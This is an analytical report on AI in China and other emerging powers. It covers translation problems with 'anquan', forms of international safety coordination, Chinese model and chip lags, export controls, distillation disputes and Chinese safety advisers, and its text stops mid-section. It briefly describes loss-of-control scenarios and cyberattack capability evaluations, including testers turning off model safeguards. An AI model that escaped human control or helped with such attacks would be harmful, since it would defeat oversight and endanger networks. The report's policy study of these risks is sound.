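# AI Development in China and Other Emerging Powers, and the Prospects for International Coordination on AI Safety

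## What states would have to coordinate, and why emerging powers matter

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether people misuse them or the systems themselves go wrong. International coordination on AI safety can range from scientists in several countries writing a joint report to governments agreeing not to train certain models. The United States and China account for most of the world's progress in AI, according to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), so discussions of coordination usually start with those two governments, and many consider no others.

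China is also the largest of the emerging powers, meaning states that are gaining economic or political weight and are outside the established group of rich, Western-aligned economies. The others that matter most for AI are India, the Gulf states, Brazil, Russia and Indonesia. These countries span three World Bank income groups: Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are high-income; China, Brazil and Indonesia are upper-middle-income; and India is lower-middle-income.

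### Basic terms

In *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, a 2016 post for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition covers any kind of system that has such an effect on society, and is deliberately broader than "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence".

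A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. That level rises as models improve, so *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation, sets no fixed threshold of size or training effort. Its definition also includes the agents and robots that developers build on such models. Compute is the hardware, mainly chips and data centres, that developers need to train and run models. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer cannot take it back after release, which complicates almost any agreement about who may use it.

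Loss of control has a fairly settled meaning in international scientific work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a scenario in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

### The double meaning of *anquan*

Chinese has one common word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security, which English-speaking engineers distinguish. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, explains that safety concerns harm a system does to its surroundings, while security concerns harm to the system from threats in its surroundings. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, English readers could see that crime and national security had become higher priorities. That change is lost if both names are translated with *anquan*. The word is even broader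 in Chinese policy, where Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, notes that it can cover extreme risks from AI, ordinary cybersecurity, and control over politically sensitive content.

A pledge from December 2024 shows the trouble this can cause. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed commitments on what the English version called "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, saw the pledge as evidence of a surprising consensus between Chinese and foreign developers on safeguards against catastrophic risk. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and political language, thought this reading too generous. Ten of the 17 signatories had also contributed to government standards, released in March 2025, that use the same word,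 *anquan*. The standards list 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise traces China's standards for generative AI to leaders' worries about content the Communist Party finds objectionable. So a foreign official who hears that a Chinese model has passed its *anquan* tests may assume it was tested for whether it helps with bioweapons, when the first items on the list concern political speech.

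Colville is right about those standards, but they don't settle what *anquan* means elsewhere. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, the pledge covered dedicated safety teams, research on frontier risks and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). When the Party leadership called for oversight of AI *anquan* in July 2024, it placed the clause after food, drug and biological safety and dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section. Sheehan therefore reads the word there as protection against large-scale threats to the public. Because the meaning of *anquan* can vary, negotiators who want an agreement on bioweapons or loss of control should name the hazard.

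Better translation would probably not be enough for states to coordinate. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares official texts from 2023 to 2025 and concludes that European officials approach AI as a product to certify, American officials as a system to optimise, and Chinese officials as infrastructure to govern together with society as a whole.

### Five things states might coordinate

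States could coordinate on shared science, warnings about incidents, common testing, limits on particular uses, and limits on development. These are listed roughly from least to most demanding for a government.

Shared science means that researchers pool evidence on what AI systems can do and how they fail, without any commitments from governments. Bengio's report is an existing example. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to its advisory panel. The published list includes China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, but not the United States. Researchers at American universities still wrote parts of the report, and two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing advised on it. This kind of work can evidently continue without a particular government as long as scientists take part. But it needs people from the countries with frontier developers,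 because companies there hold much of the evidence.

Sharing safety research with a rival can be risky, and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) compares the risks in four areas of research. But there is a precedent for sharing out of self-interest. Sheehan recalls that during the Cold War, the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union to prevent accidental nuclear detonations.

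Incident warnings require more, since a government has to admit quickly that something has gone wrong. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, argues for starting with designated emergency contact points in the relevant agencies. Xiao, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), worries that one side could mistake the other's malfunction for an attack. Warnings between the two governments that might retaliate would be enough to address that danger. But a flaw in widely used agent software can surface anywhere, so every country with systems at risk has to be part of the warning system.

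Few countries are ready for that. The World Internet Conference's experts assessed 24 of them, including China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for notifying other countries of risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises. The assessment uses public information up to August 2026, so it would miss confidential hotlines, but it's unlikely that many exist.

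Common testing would require states to agree on how to find out whether a model is dangerous. The central tool is the dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could seriously help with, for example, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. At present, results for the same model can differ depending on the risk categories, benchmarks and attack exercises that testers choose. The World Internet Conference's experts suggest that countries first exchange methods, then run joint evaluations, and only later consider accepting each other's results. Countries with frontier developers have to take part because only they can arrange access to a model before release. Countries that only buy AI also have some leverage, because they can make test results a condition of public procurement. Using that leverage takes expertise, though, and fewer than 40% of the 24 countries had stable arrangements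 for red teaming and safety audits.

Limits on particular uses would restrict how AI is applied, not what developers can build. Xiao suggests that China and the United States identify protected categories of critical infrastructure, draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities, and work together against terrorist and criminal misuse. Which states must join depends on whose behaviour the limits are meant to change. If states are promising restraint by their own agencies, only those with capable agencies need to join. If the aim is to keep terrorists from getting AI help with a pathogen, every country whose developers release capable models has to require safeguards. Once a dangerous open-weight model is released, every country where someone could run it has to enforce the limits.

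The most far-reaching agreements would limit development itself, with states agreeing not to train models beyond some point. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants such a halt, consider who would need to join in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their numbers are rough judgements. If the United States paused alone, they estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in six months. If the United States and China paused together without global enforcement, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They conclude that a halt must extend to all countries.

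Scher and colleagues' draft would outlaw training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, a count of the arithmetic done in training) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Sixteen of those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect ordinary companies and universities in many countries as well as big developers. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will is missing and that advances in AI could weaken the scheme. The World Internet Conference's experts do not include a halt to development among their five priorities for cooperation, which are evaluation, verification, incidents, agents and open models, and capacity building.

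### What gives a state weight

A state can matter to these arrangements because it builds frontier models, because it hosts or supplies compute, or because its participation and vote make an agreement legitimate to others.

China has all three kinds of influence: frontier developers, its own chip industry, and a large diplomatic following among developing countries. India matters mainly for legitimacy, because an agreement without the world's most populous country would hardly be global, though its government is also trying to develop domestic models and compute. The Gulf states, especially the UAE and Saudi Arabia, matter because they host compute. Brazil matters for its diplomacy and its vote, including in the World AI Cooperation Organization, the intergovernmental body founded in Shanghai in July 2026.

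Emerging powers might matter less if the United States and China acted together. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the two could attract nearly all other states by offering security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, and by sanctioning those that hold out. That seems plausible if Washington and Beijing cooperate, but getting them to cooperate is the hardest part. As long as they are rivals, a country that dislikes one side's terms can turn to the other for chips or models. Even a united coalition would need host countries to report where their chips are and let inspectors in, which gives a government with large data centres some bargaining power.

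Legitimacy is the most disputed of the three. China wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, and in the General Assembly Brazil's vote counts as much as America's. But Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports. Limits on development cannot work without the United States, so votes can do little to establish them while it refuses. The refusal matters less for shared science or testing methods, which other countries can adopt on their own.

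### Summits, Track 1 and Track 2

Governments have discussed these questions at a series of summits. At Bletchley Park, Britain, in November 2023, China and 28 other parties, including the United States, the European Union (EU), India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, signed a declaration on frontier risks. Russia did not sign. In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement without China, although one Chinese company, Zhipu AI, joined a separate set of company commitments. In Paris in February 2025, more than 60 signatories, including China, India and the EU, backed a statement mostly about developing AI, which the United States and Britain did not sign. The next summit was in New Delhi in February 2026. Signing these statements is weak evidence of what a government believes. Sheehan points out that the Bletchley Declaration placed no new requirements on anyone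 and that China had reason to sign just to keep its place in the discussions.

Alongside the summits, China and the United States hold Track 1 talks, between governments, and Track 2 talks, between experts who do not speak for their governments. Only Track 1 talks can produce commitments, and the two countries have held very few on AI. The first official US-China meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, made no meaningful progress. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. The two presidents did not agree to start an intergovernmental dialogue until May 2026.

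Track 2 dialogue has been steadier. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua CISS began a dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026). The participants cannot make binding commitments, but they can find where the two sides use the same words differently. A participant said in a discussion at Brookings (2025) that they realised early on that the lack of shared definitions was holding them back, and each team began writing a glossary.

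The entries on loss of control suggest that the effort was worthwhile. In Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), the American experts define it as a context in which humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) gives nearly the same definition but also includes losing control of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons when extremists extract it from a model. Most American specialists would call that misuse. Two governments could therefore agree to prevent loss of control but understand the commitment differently.

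## How close Chinese models and chips are to the American frontier

In mid-2026 the best Chinese models performed about as well as American models released four to eight months earlier. The gap in chips was far wider. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power in 2026 as the American company Nvidia. Both gaps affect the chances of an agreement. A government has less reason to slow down if it expects its rival to catch up within months, but it has something to bargain with if it controls its rival's supply of chips.

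### The main developers

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, became known abroad with its R1 model in early 2025 and released V4 Pro in April 2026. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Zhipu, now called Z.ai, in 2019. It released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and GLM-5.3 by September. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. All three companies publish the weights of these models, and Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models.

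ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has the largest audience. Its chatbot Doubao has 345 million monthly users, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), a study for the research firm SemiAnalysis. The study also ranks ByteDance's Seedance as the best video-generation model in the world. Huawei trains models too, but it matters more for its Ascend chips, which other Chinese developers use.

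Some of these firms still have little revenue by American standards. Zhipu's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, though investors valued it at about $65 billion by July 2026.

### Measuring the lag in months

The usual measure of the gap is the time between the release of a Chinese model and that of the first American model to perform as well. The main difficulty is deciding which models perform equally well.

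The American government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Model *i* has a capability θᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δⱼ − θᵢ))

CAISI estimates each model's capability and each task's difficulty from the models' test results, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty will solve it half the time. CAISI then converts the capabilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task.

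In tests by CAISI (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's, since 10^(460/400) ≈ 14. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. The American model closest to V4 Pro was GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. V4 Pro came out in April 2026, so it lagged by eight months.

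V4 Pro was eight months behind or only two, depending on the tests. On those in DeepSeek's own technical report, it was about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then two months old.

CAISI's figure is the better guide. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and two of them use private tasks that developers could hardly have trained a model on. CAISI could be biased, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls on China, and outsiders cannot inspect its private tasks. But it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a well-known science test, so a faulty set-up probably doesn't explain the difference.

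The lag was shorter for Zhipu's model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates its overall capability as close to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released on 11 December 2025, 187 days (about six months) before 16 June 2026. In cybersecurity alone, GLM-5.2 was close to Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of about four months.

### Why the estimates disagree

CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2, in per cent, depend heavily on the choice of test. Anthropic at first offered its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations.

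| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary-school competition maths (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, not public) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Building attacks on browser software (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

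All three models score near the top of the scale in maths and science, so these easier tests can no longer separate the best models. The largest gaps are on the two hardest tests. One of those, ExploitBench, is public, so secrecy is only part of the explanation.

There is good reason to distrust estimates that give the gap between American and Chinese models as a percentage. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the performance gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model leading by only 2.7% in March 2026, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, put the average gap over roughly the same year at 10% to 15%, and the June gap at 6%, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US*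 (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3% by October. These figures come from different measures, so they do not form a trend, and none of them shows how long it would take China to catch up.

Lags measured in months are also ambiguous, because developers release models at intervals and a Chinese model usually falls between two American ones in capability. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 describes three solutions: comparing the Chinese model with the nearest American model above it, with the nearest one below it, or fitting a smooth line through each country's releases and measuring the distance between the lines. On narrow cybersecurity tasks, for example, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) placed V4 Pro between GPT-5, from August 2025, and Opus 4.5, from November 2025. V4 Pro was therefore eight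 months behind if compared with GPT-5, but five if compared with Opus 4.5. scaling01 prefers fitted lines, which seems right for tracking a trend, although a line can also hide a real jump.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 looked like such a jump. It ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 for text on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and cost 40% less. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took the launch as a sign that the American lead of six to 12 months might have collapsed. But Opus 4.8 was no longer Anthropic's flagship by then, and voters' preferences are weak evidence of how well a model does difficult work.

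A week after the launch, British and American government testers published results on a harder kind of task. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured how far models got in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. On ExploitBench, the strongest American models gained full control of the target in an average of 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. Still, Kimi K3 completed the network attack in one of ten attempts, which only four publicly released closed models had done before.

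Kimi K3 was therefore ahead of other Chinese models but behind the American ones, at least in cybersecurity. These results are a narrow basis for judging the models overall. The testers had only a limited set of evaluations, and they turned off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability.

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. The gap probably narrowed in the first half of 2026. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes AISI's finding that recent open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI compared open models with closed ones, but the open models, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, were both Chinese. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with the developers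 of both models. In September, a Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware (*China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*).

Political figures have cited the shorter estimates. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, told the Commerce Department in August that Chinese models were potentially only three to six months behind, as part of an argument for more testing by CAISI.

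### Models that the public cannot see

All these lags are measured between public release dates. But a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, so the gap between what American and Chinese developers actually have can be larger. The real lag equals the public lag, plus the time the American developer held its model back, minus the time the Chinese developer held back its own. Suppose an American company finishes a model in September and releases it in December, and a Chinese company finishes an equal model the following May and releases it in June. The public lag is six months, and the real lag is eight.

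The correction is probably positive, though it would be zero if both sides held models back equally long. American developers have begun to restrict some of their strongest systems, while Chinese developers have strong commercial reasons to publish quickly, since several of them win users by releasing open weights. A count of public models can miss stronger restricted ones. In the table, Mythos Preview scored 80.1% on PortBench, while Opus 4.8, a public model from the same company, scored 60.7% in the same assessment.

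The gap between released models matters for misuse, because criminals can only use models that are available. For a pause in development, the comparison should include the unreleased models in each side's laboratories. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company could catch up within six months if America paused alone, which is close to the lag CAISI measured for GLM-5.2. That estimate would be too short if American companies have much better unreleased models.

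### Chinese chips and data centres

Huawei's flagship chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions that differ mainly in memory. AI chips need a steady supply of data, and the best ones get it from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked in layers beside the processor. China makes very little HBM, so Huawei designed the 950PR around slower memory, which suits the stage when a model reads a prompt. Huawei reserves HBM for the 950DT, which handles work that needs faster memory, such as writing the answer.

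Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 950DT has about half the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. It projects that Huawei will make about 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will ship 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Measured in H100 equivalents, Huawei's output would be 3.8% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of Epoch's estimates.

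Huawei would produce far less without foreign parts. The processors in its leading chip of 2025 came from Taiwan's TSMC, and the memory came from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei stockpiled and smuggled such parts, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out during 2026. If Huawei used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output might stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's NVL72. At an assumed price of $20,000, Huawei's 950DT chip offers as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300, but the B300 still delivers about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. Nvidia's software is also more mature, so customers get more of the chips' theoretical performance.

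Satellite images also show the same shortage. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimated how much power the computers at a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia could draw. Cottier and Bye counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images, then based their estimate on how much heat those units could remove. They left out one zone where the buildings had too few cooling towers for modern AI servers. They used signs such as moving fans and water vapour to tell which buildings were running.

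They then matched the buildings' opening dates with Huawei's chip sales, assuming four months from sale to use. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each with 0.76 times the computing power of an H100, and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together they give Horinger the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world, or about 12% at the top of the interval.

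Horinger is probably one of the largest sites in China. In a broad search, Cottier and Bye found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. Anyone using satellites to verify an agreement could find a large data centre and tell roughly when it starts up, but would still face about a fourfold uncertainty over what is inside.

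China has plenty of data-centre buildings and electricity. Everlyn and colleagues count more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity there, against 56 in the United States, although these totals include centres with few or no AI chips, and earlier estimates for China differed by a factor of 15. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) argues that China's rapid expansion of electricity supply could help it narrow the gap. Cheap power makes inefficient chips less of a drawback, but it can't make up for chips that Huawei is unable to produce.

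### Licensed and rented American chips

Chinese companies can also try to buy or rent American chips. In December 2025, President Donald Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same arithmetic performance as the H100 and more memory. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, argues against large sales. Three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. On Epoch's figures, they would equal more than three times Huawei's output for the year.

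*AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that Chinese buyers have been avoiding American chips even when licences allow the sale. A buyer who expects the US government to reverse its policy, or the Chinese government to disapprove, has good reason to choose Huawei's chips even though they perform worse.

Renting chips abroad has been more important. A Chinese company can use Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet, for example. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* ("China gets round US sanctions through the cloud", 2026) cites a *South China Morning Post* report that puts this rented capacity at about one million H100-equivalents in 2026. The forecast for the end of 2027 was 2.8 million. If the 2026 figure is right, Chinese companies rent more computing power abroad than Huawei adds in a year.

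That forecast dates from October, before the United States moved to close the route. On 19 November 2026 a rule took effect that requires a licence for advanced chips when the supplier knows they will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, said the rule aims to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026).

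*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the rule applies from roughly 760 H100s. Operators must add together the performance of linked data centres that share workloads. A million rented H100s would stay below the threshold only if they were spread over more than 1,300 separate sites, and they would then be useless for training a frontier model.

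Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the chips might end up in Chinese hands. Qualifying American-owned customers in those countries are exempt. A global agreement would need the support of Brazil and Indonesia, which now face restrictions the United States adopted because of China.

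Enforcement will be difficult because suppliers are liable only for what they know, and a data centre can change customers after the chips arrive. The rule covers such changes, but enforcing it depends on someone noticing them.

### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. A developer sends many questions to the stronger model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models. The dispute is about Chinese companies doing it with American models, whose terms of service forbid using them to build competing models.

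In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In November investigators for the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". They also said that American firms were helping to supply training data for Chinese models, and recommended penalizing illicit extraction.

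Chinese officials call such accusations groundless and see them as an attack on the country's progress in AI. The Chinese side has a reasonable case, because training on a model's answers is not the same as stealing its weights, and American companies themselves trained on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without permission. Chinese developers also give something back by publishing weights that anyone, including an American competitor, can study and build on. But none of this addresses the charge of fraudulent accounts, which would be a breach of contract even if distillation itself is acceptable.

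It is harder to establish how much of the progress comes from copying. Distillation would help least with requests that American companies try to block, such as those for cyberattacks, because there would be few good answers to copy. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this as a possible reason for Kimi K3's poor results in building cyberattacks. But Kimi K3 would show the same weakness if Moonshot had concentrated on popular public tests, or had too few chips for long training on difficult tasks.

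Other evidence suggests that Chinese developers have engineering skill of their own. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro was cheaper to run than the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability on five of seven benchmarks. And if Seedance is the world's best video generator, ByteDance can't have built it just by copying weaker American ones. The committee is probably right that distillation has shortened the lag for some language models, but the public evidence doesn't support attributing "much of" the progress to it.

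In any case, the dispute matters for the future of the gap, because a company that relies on a rival's answers can follow the rival closely but will struggle to overtake it, and will fall back if the rival cuts off access. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months as chip controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect.

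### Do export controls preserve the American lead?

Supporters of the controls can point to the chip figures. American restrictions keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, out of China. As a result, SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that makes Huawei's processors, is unlikely to get beyond 5-nanometre-class chips before the end of the decade. Huawei announced a faster schedule for new chips in September 2026, but Somala and Bye (2026) took account of it in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* and still thought Huawei unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030. CFR reaches the same conclusion and expects China's shortage to get worse because demand for computing power is growing so fast.

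The American lead in chips has not produced a similar lead in models. Huawei produces about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia, yet Chinese models trail American ones by only months, and the gap shrank in early 2026. Rented chips, stockpiled parts and distillation are probably part of the reason the gap is so small. Developers who follow can also skip many failed experiments because they already know a method works. So export controls may do less to limit the quality of the best Chinese model than to limit how many experiments Chinese companies can run and how many customers they can serve.

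Opponents of the controls argue that they are creating the competitor they were meant to prevent. In 2025 a Huawei executive claimed that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American curbs, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Huawei's production is on course to nearly double in 2026. Hart describes a reported plan by DeepSeek to install 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. Hart also describes an official target of 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2030, with $532 billion of planned investment over five years. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible and how close China is to training frontier models entirely on its own hardware.

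These plans are less impressive next to the supply figures. DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would be half of all the 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026, and would provide roughly as much computing power as Horinger does now. If the official target refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it is equivalent to about ten million H100s by 2030, less than half the computing power Nvidia will ship in 2026 alone.

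Chinese memory production is growing quickly, and Epoch expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory will rise from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times. The two 2028 gaps multiply to about 100, so Huawei's output from Chinese memory alone stays near 1% of Nvidia's.

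It is also unclear how much of the investment the controls caused. China made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal in 2015, seven years before the broad American restrictions of October 2022. But the controls have given Chinese AI companies, which used to prefer Nvidia, a strong reason to help Huawei improve by using its chips and software.

On this evidence, the export controls will keep China short of computing power until at least 2030, while also making Chinese companies more determined to do without American suppliers. Replacing those suppliers will take years, because Huawei's growth depends for now on parts that the controls make scarce. It should become clearer in 2027 whether the shortage also widens the gap between Chinese and American models. By then Huawei will have used up its foreign memory chips, and Chinese companies will no longer be able to rent large numbers of American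 chips abroad without a licence.

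## The Chinese experts and officials who shape AI safety policy

A chip shortage limits what Chinese companies can build, but only the Communist Party's leaders could agree to restrict those companies deliberately. The leaders take technical advice from a fairly small group of scientists and policy scholars, some of whom think advanced AI could wipe out humanity. They also listen to the ministries responsible for security and industry, which mostly worry about other things.

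### How experts reach the leadership

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes academics as a main source of policy ideas in China's political system. The paper draws on dozens of interviews.

Experts can reach China's top leaders most directly by lecturing to the Politburo, the Party's 24 most senior officials, who sometimes invite them to study sessions. The Politburo has held two sessions on AI, in 2018 and on 25 April 2025. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the second. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), by the state news agency Xinhua, also reports that Xi Jinping stressed self-reliance and practical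 applications. DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among specialists hosted by Stanford University, calls Xinhua's report the most extensive public account of the session, so outsiders cannot tell whether the warnings came from Zheng.

Three months later, Zheng spoke publicly about the safety of frontier AI for the first time, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's main annual AI event. Zheng argued that once AI is in charge of its own training, it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control", according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

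Experts can help write official texts by serving on government committees. Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University, chaired a science ministry advisory committee that published ethical norms for AI in 2021. One norm was that AI should always remain under human control. The norms were not legally binding, so companies could ignore them.

Standards groups have more practical power, because regulators can turn a standard into a requirement. In March 2026 TC260, the Chinese standards committee for cybersecurity, set up a working group on AI safety and made Zhou Bowen its chair. The four vice-chairs come from the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the police ministry, a state centre that evaluates IT security, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called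 for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Four days later TC260 published more ordinary priorities for the year, including AI agents, human-like chatbots, guardrails and the protection of personal data.

Zhou also directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, where he can turn his opinions into research programmes. In 2024 he proposed a "45-degree law", under which safety should improve in proportion to capability. The name refers to the diagonal line that AI would follow on a graph of safety against capability. The laboratory has since built a framework for managing severe risks and a set of model tests around the idea. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning agency, praised the law as a leading example of Chinese thinking on frontier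 safety.

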